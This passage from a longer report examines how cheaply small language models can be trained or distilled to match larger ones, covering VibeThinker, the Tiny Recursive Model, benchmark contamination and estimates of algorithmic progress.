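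| R1 (671 billion parameters, 37 billion active) | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| 32 billion parameters | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

The smallest student scores 11% lower than the largest on MATH-500, but 60% lower on AIME. A developer who reported only MATH-500 could claim that a model with less than a twentieth of the teacher's active parameters had kept nearly all of the teacher's ability.

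The smallest student's GPQA score is 46% lower than the largest student's, but this understates the loss because each question has four options, so guessing gives about 25%. The largest student scores 37 points above that level and the smallest scores 9 points above it, so the margin over guessing shrinks by about three quarters.

The students differ in their starting models as well as in size. The two smallest started from versions of Qwen2.5 specialized in mathematics, and the two larger ones from general versions. The small students' narrower pre-training may explain some of the decline on GPQA. It probably also helped them on the mathematics tests, so general models of their size might have done even worse there.

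### Does cheap training create ability or bring it out?

Surprisingly, fine-tuning on 1,000 examples can nearly double a model's AIME score. Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that the model had already seen a great deal of reasoning in pre-training, and that fine-tuning "just activates it". *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) draws the same conclusion from the experiment more firmly, describing the ability as "latent in pretrained weights".

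Two details of the s1 experiment support this view. First, Claude judged only 53.6% of the 1,000 solutions to be correct, so the model is unlikely to have learned much new mathematics from them. It more likely learned to work at length and check its steps. Second, training on 59 times as many examples raised the AIME score only from 50.0 to 53.3, which is well within the margin of error.

Reinforcement learning also depends on what a model can already do. In DeepSeek's method, the model writes 16 responses to a question, and the program compares each score with those of the others:

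advantage = (score of the response − average score of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's scores

The program makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If the model gets a question wrong all 16 times, every response has the same score and there is nothing to learn from the answers. The model therefore has to succeed occasionally for training to improve its success rate. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* summarizes the argument in its subtitle, "It's Sparse Policy Selection, Not Capability Learning".

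DeepSeek argues that reinforcement learning can do more than this. One version of the opposing view is that recent base models have already been trained on reasoning written by models like o1, which is now common on the internet. To rule this out, DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba released in August 2024, a month before OpenAI released its first reasoning model. After about 10,000 steps, the model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's post-trained version. This is good evidence that the model was not copying the style of o1, but it does not show that the ability was new, because the model had already been trained on a large amount of ordinary mathematics.

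Another test is whether the original model can catch up with more attempts. Muennighoff and colleagues had the original Qwen model answer each question up to 64 times and took the most common answer, but it still did worse than s1. That counts against the simplest form of the activation view. However, a majority vote doesn't show whether the right answer was among the attempts but was outvoted.

A short fine-tuning run like s1's probably brings out mostly abilities the base model already has. A long reinforcement learning run may start the same way and then add new abilities, because a model that has become reliable at easy steps can begin to solve problems that combine them. Both methods depend heavily on the base model. Qwen2-Math-7B improved with reinforcement learning, while DeepSeek's own model of the same size did not, and NovaSky's recipe produced only modest gains on models with 7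 billion and 14 billion parameters.

Both views imply that the low cost of this training depends on a much larger cost that someone else has paid. They differ more in what they imply about open-weight models. If cheap training mainly activates existing abilities, a newly released base model may have skills that its developer never measured and that anyone can bring out for a few dollars.

### The Claude allegations and the savings from distillation

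A company can distill a competitor's model without permission, since it needs only the text the model produces. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies, MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot, of training on Claude's outputs. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that MiniMax could have obtained about 100 billion tokens from its exchanges with Claude. That is about 23 times as much text as DeepSeek used to distill R1, so it was enough to matter. The estimate does not show how much MiniMax's models gained, and the accusation comes from a competitor.

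How much pre-training compute distillation saves depends heavily on the test. Epoch AI found that ordinary models needed several orders of magnitude more pre-training compute to match the distilled Qwen models' scores on MATH, but only several times as much to match their scores on GPQA Diamond.

Estimates of how much compute distillation saves are lower and less certain for broad ability than for narrow tasks. Olmo 3, an open model from Ai2, beat the best open models of its size on multiple benchmarks with a sixth as many training tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training, so Epoch AI treats sixfold as the upper limit on what distillation saved in that case. Epoch AI also treats OpenAI's "mini" models as distilled versions of larger ones. They probably have several times fewer parameters, yet human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. From this patchy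 evidence, Epoch AI guesses that distillation can reduce the compute needed for broad ability several-fold, but probably not tenfold. None of these estimates includes the compute used for the teacher model.

The saving from distillation may also shrink. In *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, Lambert (2026) argues that distillation is becoming less relevant as reinforcement learning grows, because models now learn more from their own experience than from a teacher. Epoch AI agrees that a developer who wants reliable reasoning in many settings will probably still have to do large-scale reinforcement learning.

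### What "matches a larger model" means

When developers write that a small model matches a larger one, they usually mean that the two score about the same on particular tests. This is a much weaker claim than equal ability overall, and the result depends on how long each model could reason, how many attempts it had and which version of the larger model the developer chose. Someone who wants to replace the larger model needs similar results on everything they use it for.

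Sina Weibo, a Chinese social media company, built VibeThinker-1.5B by post-training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a model that Alibaba had pre-trained mainly on mathematics. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) report in *Tiny Model, Big Logic* that the post-training took 3,900 H800 GPU-hours, or $7,800 at $2 an hour. Fine-tuning first taught the model to produce many different solutions to each problem, and reinforcement learning then made the correct ones more likely.

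The reinforcement learning gave extra weight to questions at the edge of the model's ability. If the model answers a question correctly a share p of the time, the weight is:

weight = exp(−λD), where D = p ln(p ÷ 0.5) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p) ÷ 0.5)

When the model is right half the time, D is zero and the question gets its full weight. D rises to 0.69 when the model is always right or always wrong. The constant λ sets how sharply the weight falls as D rises.

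Xu and colleagues emphasize that VibeThinker-1.5B beat DeepSeek-R1, which has over 400 times as many parameters, on three mathematics tests. Their comparison used the original R1 from January 2025, although DeepSeek had released a stronger version that May. The May scores below come from *VibeThinker-3B* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), Weibo's report on its next model. HMMT is another mathematics competition, and LiveCodeBench tests programming.

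| Test | VibeThinker-1.5B | R1, January 2025 | R1, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 80.3 | 79.8 | – |
| AIME 2025 | 74.4 | 70.0 | 87.5 |
| HMMT 2025 | 50.4 | 41.7 | 79.4 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 55.9 | 65.9 | – |
| GPQA Diamond | 46.7 | 71.5 | 81.0 |

The result in mathematics is still remarkable, because the starting model scored only 4.3 on AIME 2025. But the claim of parity holds only for mathematics and the older R1. On AIME 2024 the lead is half a point, which is less than one problem. On GPQA, VibeThinker-1.5B is 25 points behind R1. The 2025 report acknowledges this gap and presents the model as evidence of what small models can do, not as a product ready for use.

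The price comparison is also narrow because it covers only post-training and excludes the cost of the base models. The report puts VibeThinker's post-training cost at 1/30 to 1/60 of the cost for R1 and MiniMax-M1, a Chinese reasoning model with 456 billion parameters. Its own figures of $294,000 for R1 and $535,000 for MiniMax-M1 give 1/38 and 1/69. Pre-training a model with 1.5 billion parameters costs about $14,000 per trillion tokens at the same GPU price and 35% utilization, which is nearly twice the cost of all of VibeThinker's post-training.

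### The Tiny Recursive Model

*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025), from a Samsung laboratory in Montreal, describes the Tiny Recursive Model, which was trained from random weights without a pretrained base or a teacher model. It has 7 million parameters, less than 1/90,000 of R1's total. Training it for the ARC-AGI puzzles took about three days on four H100s, which would cost about $580 at $2 per GPU-hour.

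An ARC puzzle shows two or three pairs of colored grids. In each pair, the same hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The Tiny Recursive Model keeps a current answer and a set of numbers that serve as working notes. A network with only two layers updates the notes six times and then revises the answer, and it repeats this cycle three times. The whole process runs up to 16 times per puzzle, so the two-layer network performs as many successive computations as a very deep one.

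| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 15.8% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.0% | 4.9% |
| Tiny Recursive Model | 44.6% | 7.8% |
| Grok 4 | 66.7% | 16.0% |

Beating Gemini 2.5 Pro with such a small network was an achievement, and the organizers gave it first place among the competition's papers (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026). But Grok 4 scored well above it in Jolicoeur-Martineau's own comparison, and the models had very different tasks. The language models had learned from general text and received the puzzles as new problems. The Tiny Recursive Model belongs to a group of models that learn from scratch on the competition's own tasks, according to *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025). It trained on about 1,000 altered versions of each puzzle, with rotated grids or swapped colors, for example. It then answered all the versions and submitted the most common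 answers.

The network produces only grids, not language, and Jolicoeur-Martineau trained separate models for ARC, Sudoku and mazes. The version that was best at Sudoku got 87.4% of the puzzles right but solved none of the mazes. Adding layers made the Sudoku results worse, so it isn't clear that a larger model of this kind would be more general. The experiment is strong evidence that a specialized network can be very cheap, but little evidence about the cost of a general one.

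### Contamination, targeted training and missing facts

A high score can overstate ability if the training data contained the test questions, a problem called contamination. Developers usually try to prevent it by removing training text that shares a run of words with a test question, and both DeepSeek and Weibo used a run of ten words. DeepSeek removed about six million texts from its mathematics data alone, but *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that this method misses paraphrases and that tests from before 2024 may be contaminated.

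Tests newer than a model's training data give better protection against contamination. Xu and colleagues point out that VibeThinker's base model came out in September 2024, before the AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025 problems were public. That rules out contamination in pre-training, though not in the post-training data that Weibo collected later. The AIME 2024 problems could have been in the base model's training data, but it scored only 6.7 on them, so it had probably not memorized the answers.

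The 2025 report also describes a dispute about MATH-500. One group of researchers found signs that Qwen2.5-7B had been trained on test problems, which could explain why its score rose even when reinforcement learning rewarded wrong answers. Another group argued that the model was already good at this kind of problem, so almost any training signal could bring the ability out. Under either explanation, a Qwen model's gain on MATH-500 is weak evidence that a new training method works.

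Targeted training is harder to detect because it breaks no rule. A developer can train on thousands of problems very similar to those in a popular test without including the test itself. The model does get better at such problems, but its score no longer reliably indicates its other abilities. Lambert reports many complaints that Alibaba had tuned its Qwen 3.5 model to benchmarks, and warns that an average over several tests can hide a very poor result on one of them. Epoch AI considers distilled models especially prone to this problem.

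The clearest weakness of small models is factual knowledge. A model can do well on reasoning tests and still do poorly on factual questions. In DeepSeek's comparison, OpenAI's o1-mini scored 63.6 on the AIME 2024 math problems, while GPT-4o scored 9.3. On SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, o1-mini scored only 7.0 and GPT-4o scored 38.2.

A plausible reason is that a method such as checking a result by substitution works in thousands of problems, so a model can store it once and use it often. The boiling point of one compound doesn't help with another, so each fact must be stored separately. Longer reasoning can't easily make up for a fact that a model never stored. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) draws the conclusion in its title from tests of 14 reasoning models at different lengths of reasoning.

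### VibeThinker-3B

One of the strongest claims of 2026 for a small model again comes from Weibo, which released the 3-billion-parameter VibeThinker-3B in June. Xu and colleagues compared it with some of the leading models of late 2025 and early 2026 on benchmarks including IMO-AnswerBench, which contains 400 problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad, and OJBench, which tests competitive programming.

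| Model | AIME 2026 | IMO-AnswerBench | OJBench | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VibeThinker-3B | 94.3 | 76.4 | 38.6 | 70.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 (671 billion parameters) | 94.2 | 78.3 | 48.4 | 82.4 |
| Kimi K2.5 (1 trillion) | 93.3 | 81.8 | 54.7 | 87.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (undisclosed) | 91.7 | 83.1 | 58.8 | 91.9 |

Contamination is unlikely to explain all of this. The group also tested the model on 32 programming problems from LeetCode contests held between late April and the end of May 2026, only weeks before the report came out. The model wrote four solutions to each problem, and 123 of the 128 were correct. GPT-5.2 got 122 and Claude Opus 4.6 got 111.

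All four models in the table score close to the maximum on AIME 2026, so that test barely distinguishes them. The larger models do better than VibeThinker-3B on the harder tests. Gemini leads it by 7 points on IMO-AnswerBench, 20 on OJBench and 22 on GPQA. Size alone does not explain the GPQA gap, since Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B scored 76.2 with only a billion more parameters than VibeThinker-3B. VibeThinker-3B's focus on mathematics and programming probably explains some of it.

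The highest AIME score in the report, 97.1, required extra computation at inference. The model wrote 32 solutions to each problem, checked five key claims in each, and gave more weight to answers whose claims passed the check. Writing 32 solutions with 3 billion parameters takes as much arithmetic as writing one of the same length with 96 billion, which is more than twice R1's 37 billion active parameters. The same procedure raised the GPQA score by less than three points.

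The VibeThinker-3B report emphasizes the model's small size more than its low cost, and it has no cost table like the one for the 1.5-billion-parameter model. Training started from Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, used reasoning from unnamed "strong teacher models" and went through more stages than the smaller model's training, so the incremental cost was probably well above $7,800.

### When narrow ability is enough

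Many users don't need the breadth that such models lack. A company that wants software to check calculations or write short programs has no use for a model that can also answer questions about medieval history. Lambert reports that several businesses building AI agents have asked for small, specialized models to handle repetitive parts of the work, and he considers this market underserved. Small models are also much cheaper to run. Weibo estimates that serving VibeThinker-1.5B costs 20 to 70 times less than serving the leading large models, and says it can run on a phone.

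Missing knowledge is also easier to supply than missing skill. A user can connect a model to a search engine or give it the relevant documents. DeepSeek expects web access would substantially improve R1's score on GPQA. Someone who needs several abilities can use several specialized models if the task divides neatly between them.

The same reasoning applies to people who want to cause harm. A criminal looking for flaws in software needs a model that is good at that task, regardless of its score on general knowledge. Programming is also one of the areas where cheap training works best, because a computer can check the results. A downloaded model also lacks the safeguards of an online service. In DeepSeek's own safety tests, R1 gave unsafe answers 8.5% of the time with the company's filtering system and 25.2% without it.

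The cheap gains described in this section are in mathematics, programming and puzzles, where examples are plentiful and programs can check the answers. Many harmful projects also need obscure facts, practical laboratory skill or weeks of work on problems with no quick test of success, and small models are weak on at least the obscure facts. A high AIME score or a low GPQA score is therefore weak evidence about whether a cheap model is dangerous. Evaluators have to test the model on the harmful task itself, with the search tools and documents that a real user would have.

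## How fast the compute needed for a given capability falls

Much of the ability of the cheap models in the last two sections came from work that others had paid for. These models also came out later than the models they matched, and matching an existing model takes less compute every year. Estimates of the yearly reduction range from a factor of 1.6 to a factor of 60. If a capability needs 10²⁵ FLOP today, it would need about 4 × 10²⁴ in two years at the lower rate and less than 3 × 10²¹ at the higher one.

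### Software progress, cheaper chips and cheaper use

Software progress is the yearly fall in the training compute needed for a given capability that comes from better algorithms, data or training methods. Anson Ho of Epoch AI explains it with a graph that has capability on the vertical axis and training compute on the horizontal axis, where each step is ten times the one before. A developer who trains models of several sizes with the same recipe gets a rising line. A better recipe shifts the line to the left, so each level of capability takes less compute. If the shift is threefold, 10²⁴ FLOP with the new recipe produces as good a model as 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP with the old one.

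Hardware progress is a separate trend that lowers the price of each FLOP but not the number of FLOP needed. According to Epoch AI, AI chip performance per dollar has grown by a factor of 1.49 a year since 2023. It barely changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to NVIDIA's Blackwell chips. A more cautious long-run assumption is a factor of 1.3 a year. The two trends multiply, so threefold software progress and 1.3-fold hardware progress a year would together cut the cost of training a given capability by a factor of 3.9 each year.

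The price of using a model is a separate measure, and it has fallen fastest. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, measured the lowest price of reaching given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. That price has fallen by about 47% per quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that this is four times the pace of price declines in DNA sequencing and six times the pace in computing hardware.

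Individual comparisons can show much larger price drops than the average. *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026) repeats one from Epoch AI's report. OpenAI's o3 cost about $0.30 per question to score 75% on GPQA Diamond in January 2025, and GPT-5.6 Luna did about as well for $0.0004 in mid-2026. That is a 725-fold drop in under 18 months, compared with about 40-fold at the average rate. In an older analysis, Epoch AI found rates from 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the score.

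These prices don't measure the cost of training. The price of an answer depends on the model's size, the chips and software that serve it, and the seller's profit margin. A developer can lower the price by spending more on training, since a small model that trains for longer can match a larger one and costs less to run. Patel and Han (2026) say in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* that this is part of why frontier models are trained up to 100 times past the point that would be most efficient for training alone.

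*The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates how much of the fall in the price of using models is due to software. It takes the price trend for open-weight models, where changes in profit margins should matter less, and divides it by the fall in hardware prices. The result is a fall of about threefold a year. This measures the compute needed to answer a question, and training could become cheaper at a different rate.

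### What it costs to train GPT-2 again

The clearest way to see training costs fall is to train a new model that matches an old one. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, is a common choice because its largest version has only 1.5 billion parameters. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, has matched it with two public training programs, llm.c and nanochat.

| Year | Training run | Hardware and time | Approximate cost |
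|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI's GPT-2 | 32 TPU v3 devices, one week | $43,000 |
| 2024 | llm.c | 8 H100s, 24 hours | $672 |
| Early 2026 | nanochat | 8 H100s, 3 hours | $73 |

The cost in dollars fell by a factor of about 590 in seven years, or 2.5 per year. Software progress accounts for only part of that fall.

The 64-fold drop between 2019 and 2024 has three parts. OpenAI never published how much text GPT-2 processed, but Karpathy puts it at 100 billion tokens. If that is right, the calculation goes as follows:

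- **Cheaper arithmetic: 5.4×.** A TPU v3 device had a peak speed of 420 trillion FLOP per second and rented for $8 an hour. An H100 has a 16-bit peak of 989 trillion and cost Karpathy $3.50 an hour.
- **Fewer FLOP: 3.3×.** The llm.c run needed about 30 billion tokens, because it used a filtered collection of educational web pages and did not repeat the same text many times.
- **Better utilization: 3.6×.** By the usual formula, OpenAI's run achieved about 11% of its hardware's peak speed and the llm.c run about 40%.

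Only the 3.3× is software progress in the sense used here, and it averages less than 1.3× a year over five years. If GPT-2 really processed 200 billion tokens, the reduction in FLOP would double and the gain in utilization would halve. The total would stay the same, so a falling price alone cannot show how fast software is improving.

The llm.c run took 192 GPU-hours. A year and a half later, the nanochat run took about 24 on the same type of chip, an eightfold reduction. The targets differed slightly, however, because Karpathy compared the llm.c model with GPT-2 on one test of common sense and the nanochat model on the average of 22 tests.

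The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest that began in 2024, has a stricter target. Entrants use eight H100s to train a language model with about 124 million active parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2. The fastest run to reach a loss of 3.28 on a fixed set of web text wins. By 2026, entrants had cut the time about 30-fold. Nearly all the gain came from needing fewer FLOP, and other improvements, such as keeping the chips busier, contributed a factor of only about 1.1.

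The contest started from a GPT-2-style design, so its 30-fold gain covers the seven years of improvements since 2019, which is a factor of 1.6 a year. Spreading the gain over only the contest's two years would overstate the pace, at more than 5 a year, because entrants could use ideas published long before it began. The 1.6 also excludes better data, because the contest fixes the dataset. A rough allowance for better data raises the total gain to 300-fold, or a factor of about 2.2 a year.

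Some of the winning tricks probably work only at this size, so the speedruns are poor evidence about large models. They are unusually good evidence about very small ones, because anyone can inspect every record.

Another way to measure progress is to compare the performance of models trained with similar compute. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b, from August 2025, took about as much training compute as GPT-3 did in 2020, but does far better on MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers 57 subjects. The older GPT models show how MMLU scores rise with compute, which makes it possible to estimate how much compute the older methods would have needed to match gpt-oss-20b's score. Ho estimates that the implied software progress is 2- to 5-fold a year, or roughly 32- to 3,000-fold over five years. OpenAI may have trained gpt-oss-20b on text from a larger model, and the comparison leaves out that model's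 compute.

### Estimates from many models

The standard estimate of how fast the compute needed falls comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). They gathered published results for language models from 2012 to 2023 on Wikitext and Penn Treebank, two collections of text used to test how well a model predicts the next word. They then fitted an equation relating prediction error to parameters, data and year. The compute needed for a given error halved about every eight months, or fell by a factor of 2.5 to 2.8 a year. With updated data, the 95% confidence interval for the yearly factor runs from 1.5 to 64.

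*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) notes that this fits well with the threefold result in *The Price of Progress* and a guess of about fourfold by Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because *The Price of Progress* measures the cost of using models and Amodei did not publish a calculation.

Parker Whitfill, an economist, raised a more serious problem. The 2024 equation assumes that all developers have equally good software at any given time. In fact, some have better algorithms and data than others, and these differences may be correlated with compute. If the developers with the most compute also have the best software, the equation attributes some of the software's gains to compute and underestimates software progress. If developers with less compute have better software, it overestimates software progress. Ho calls the criticism "potentially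 quite a devastating rebuttal" of his own paper, and says the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower. The compute needed would then halve every six years instead of every eight months.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used a method that avoids part of this problem. Benchmarks quickly become too easy, so no single one covers many years. The researchers combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale of capability. They assumed that a model's score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve, which depends on the gap between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty. They then related capability to compute:

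capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is the gain in capability from more compute, and b is the quality of the software. To separate the two, the estimate of k uses families of models that one developer trained with the same recipe at several sizes. Only Meta's Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 families had enough data, and their average k was 0.168. Among models at the frontier of capability, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6, each year.

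That result depends heavily on which Llama family supplies the slope:

| Family used for k | k | Yearly fall in compute | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 5× | 2× to 10× |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 4× | 1× to 10× |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 20× | 7× to 50× |

Because of the exponent, a modest difference in k produces a fivefold difference in the answer. Ho and colleagues distrust the Llama 3.1 result but found no good reason to exclude it. Their equation also assumes that better software saves the same proportion of compute in small runs as in large ones.

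### Catching up is faster than moving ahead

All these estimates mix two questions. The first is how quickly the compute needed to reach a capability falls once a model has reached it. The second is how much further a given amount of compute goes toward capabilities that no model yet has.

Catching up should be easier than advancing the frontier, because followers can learn from the leader's methods and train on its outputs. It is also easier to measure, because both models exist. Measuring progress at the frontier directly would require knowing how well an old recipe would have worked with an amount of compute that nobody used with it at the time. The catch-up rate is the relevant one for low-budget models.

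The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates the catch-up rate for models released from 2023 to 2025. For each of a series of scores on Artificial Analysis's index of ten benchmarks, it identifies the models that reached that score with record-low training compute, then fits a line through those records. The compute needed falls by a factor of 16 a year on the median line, and by a factor of about 60 on a weighted average of the lines.

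The lines fall at rates ranging from a factor of 2 a year to a factor of 30,000 a year. Each line goes through at most eight models, and some cover only a few weeks. The steepest begins with xAI's Grok 3 in February 2025 and ends less than seven months later.

One critic objected that the result depends heavily on Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B. Both are widely thought to have used extra compute to make up for inefficient software, which made them unusually easy to catch up with. Rerunning the analysis without them lowered the weighted average from 57 to 44 but left the median at about 16. The critic accepted that threefold a year is too low an estimate for the rate of catching up.

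Another problem is that developers of later models are more likely to have tuned them to popular benchmarks. Later models also reason at length before they answer, which moves some of the compute from training to use. The data also exclude many closed models because outsiders don't know how much compute went into them. MIRI's own forecast for the following year was a factor of 20, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

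### Why the gains grow with scale

An improvement can save different proportions of compute in different runs. A new recipe can make the line on Ho's graph steeper as well as shifting it to the left. The proportion saved then grows with the size of the run, from small to very large.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this possibility in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They wanted to know which inventions were responsible for the 22,000-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023 that the 2024 paper had implied. They started with a modern transformer of 3.6 million parameters, replaced one part at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

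Most changes saved little compute. A newer activation function, the formula applied to each number inside the network, saved about 15%, and newer schedules for the size of the training steps saved less than 5%. The separately measured gains from four modern parts multiply to a 3.4-fold improvement in efficiency, but changing all four together made a transformer only 1.3 times more efficient. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that an old part works poorly in an otherwise modern design, so testing it alone exaggerates the benefit of its replacement.

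The transformer was the exception. Before 2017, the leading language models were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which read text one token at a time. Gundlach and colleagues trained both designs at a range of sizes. The modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at about 10¹⁵ FLOP (a revised calculation gives 7.9) and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. Between those points, each tenfold increase in compute multiplied the transformer's advantage by about 2.6.

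If that pattern continued, the advantage at 10²³ FLOP would be about 14,000-fold. Ho estimates more than 20,000-fold from the fitted curves. The experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP for transformers and below 10¹⁷ for LSTMs, so both numbers are extrapolations across at least five orders of magnitude, and a small error in the slope would change them by a large factor.

In their revised figures, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total gain of 3,360-fold by 2023, at the 1.3 × 10²² FLOP of that year's largest runs in their trend. It has three parts:

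- The switch from LSTMs to transformers contributed a factor of 352.
- A better balance between model size and data contributed 3.7. Researchers at Google DeepMind showed in 2022 that developers had been training models that were too large on too little text.
- Everything else they tested or took from the literature contributed 2.6.

The total is equivalent to a 2.1-fold gain a year. The 22,000-fold gain is 6.5 times as large as this total, and better data or many small inventions could explain the difference.

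If each year's models use more compute than the last, the transformer's efficiency advantage over the LSTM keeps growing even without new inventions. Gundlach and colleagues show that as developers scale up mixture-of-experts models, the models' efficiency relative to LSTMs rises by 63% a year. The same models stay about twice as efficient as ordinary transformers throughout, so the rate of progress against that baseline is zero. A trend measured from an old baseline can therefore look fast even when current developers gain no new efficiency.

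### What scale dependence means for small budgets

Developers who train small models get much less from such inventions. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* compares two totals from the first version of the Gundlach paper. Efficiency rose 21,400-fold with compute growing as it did historically, but only 155-fold with compute held at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Over 2012 to 2023, a 155-fold gain works out to a factor of about 1.6 a year, the same as in the speedruns. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues put the total gain at around 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain from a decade of better hardware.

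However, "small" in these experiments means extremely small. At 35% utilization and $2 per GPU-hour, 10¹⁸ FLOP costs about $1.60 on an H100, while $1,000 buys about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, hundreds of times more. A low-budget developer who trains from scratch is therefore far above the scale at which the transformer's advantage is modest, though still far below the frontier.

Every serious developer also uses the transformer already, so switching to it will not make next year's models any cheaper to train. Future savings depend on new inventions. If the important ones show their full value only in large runs, small developers are at a disadvantage, because a researcher with a few GPUs could test such an invention, see a gain of only 10%, and give up on it.

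Mixture-of-experts may be an example of an improvement whose advantage grows with compute. Gundlach and colleagues credit it with a constant factor of two, but Forethought cites two later studies that both find the gain increasing with scale. They disagree about its size, with one putting it at sevenfold at 10²² FLOP and the other at 20-fold at 10²⁰ FLOP.

### Better data as a rival explanation

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argues in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* that the term "algorithmic progress" is misleading because most of the improvement comes from better training data. Developers once trained on almost unfiltered web pages. Now they filter the text heavily, choose the mixture carefully, and add artificial examples of the tasks they want the model to do. They also buy data, and the data company Surge AI alone has had yearly revenue of more than $1 billion.

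For each year from 2019 to 2025, Patel and Han chose one published model recipe and one public dataset, and pre-trained the combinations from scratch with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. They compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, because the loss is not comparable between models trained on different text. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, switching from the oldest dataset to the newest helped as much as a 12-fold increase in compute, while switching from the oldest recipe to the newest helped only as much as a 3.7-fold increase.

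Patel and Han measured a joint improvement of 1.57-fold a year, or 15-fold over six years. That is barely more than the gain from data alone, and far less than the 44-fold total the two gains would give if they multiplied. Patel and Han describe the two kinds of gain as mostly independent, based on benchmark scores, but the gains overlap a good deal when measured by compute saved.

The experiment does not refute Gundlach and colleagues, because it starts in 2019, after the switch to transformers, and its runs are too small to show gains that appear only at scale. Patel and Han add that much model research was meant to make large runs possible, for example by keeping training stable, and that a measure of efficiency does not capture this benefit.

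Small developers benefit more from better data than from scale-dependent algorithms. A small model has little capacity to spare for poor text, so it gains most from careful filtering. A large model can absorb almost everything, and Forethought cites evidence that filtering can even do harm when compute is plentiful. Good datasets are also free to download. Low-budget developers have benefited from a large share of recent progress if Millidge is right, but from much less if most of it came from scale-dependent inventions.

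Ho thinks both explanations are partly right but neither fully accounts for the numbers. Capabilities kept improving in 2025 without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale.

### How the estimates compare

| Estimate | What it covers | Period | Yearly fall in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| NanoGPT speedruns | Next-token prediction, with fixed data and model size | 2019–2026 | 1.6× |
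| Patel and Han | Ten easy benchmarks, pre-training up to 10¹⁹ FLOP | 2019–2025 | 1.6× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Next-token prediction, extrapolated to large runs | 2012–2023 | 2.1× |
| The 2024 paper | Next-word prediction, pre-training only | 2012–2023 | 2.5× to 2.8× |
| Ho and colleagues | 38 benchmarks, mostly pre-training | To 2025 | 6× (1× to 50×) |
| MIRI | Catching up on ten benchmarks, with post-training | 2023–2025 | 16× to 60× |

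The low estimates come from controlled experiments with small models, or from tests of plain prediction. The high ones come from recent models and from benchmarks in subjects such as mathematics and science, where post-training helps most. Early reasoning models alone improved results on these benchmarks by about as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute would. The estimates measure different things, so they conflict less than they seem to.

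In February 2026, Ho's best guess was that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 10 a year across all training, including post-training, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. Ho says this guess might change from one day to the next, and gives a reason to doubt it. At that rate, the compute needed should have fallen nearly a million-fold between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years apart, yet their designs are fairly similar. For broad capability, "several times a year" is about as precise as the evidence allows. For a small model trained from scratch on public data, a factor near 2 a year is better supported.

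### What the rates mean for a $100 million run

Suppose a final training run costs $100 million today. The table shows what reaching the same capability would cost two years later, at several rates of software progress and two rates of hardware progress. For example, with threefold software progress and 1.3-fold hardware progress a year, the cost is $100 million ÷ (3 × 1.3)², or about $6.6 million.

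| Software progress per year | Share of the original compute needed | Cost with hardware gains of 1.3× | Cost with hardware gains of 1.49× |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6× | 39% | $23 million | $18 million |
| 2× | 25% | $15 million | $11 million |
| 3× | 11% | $6.6 million | $5.0 million |
| 10× | 1% | $0.6 million | $0.5 million |
| 50× | 0.04% | $24,000 | $18,000 |

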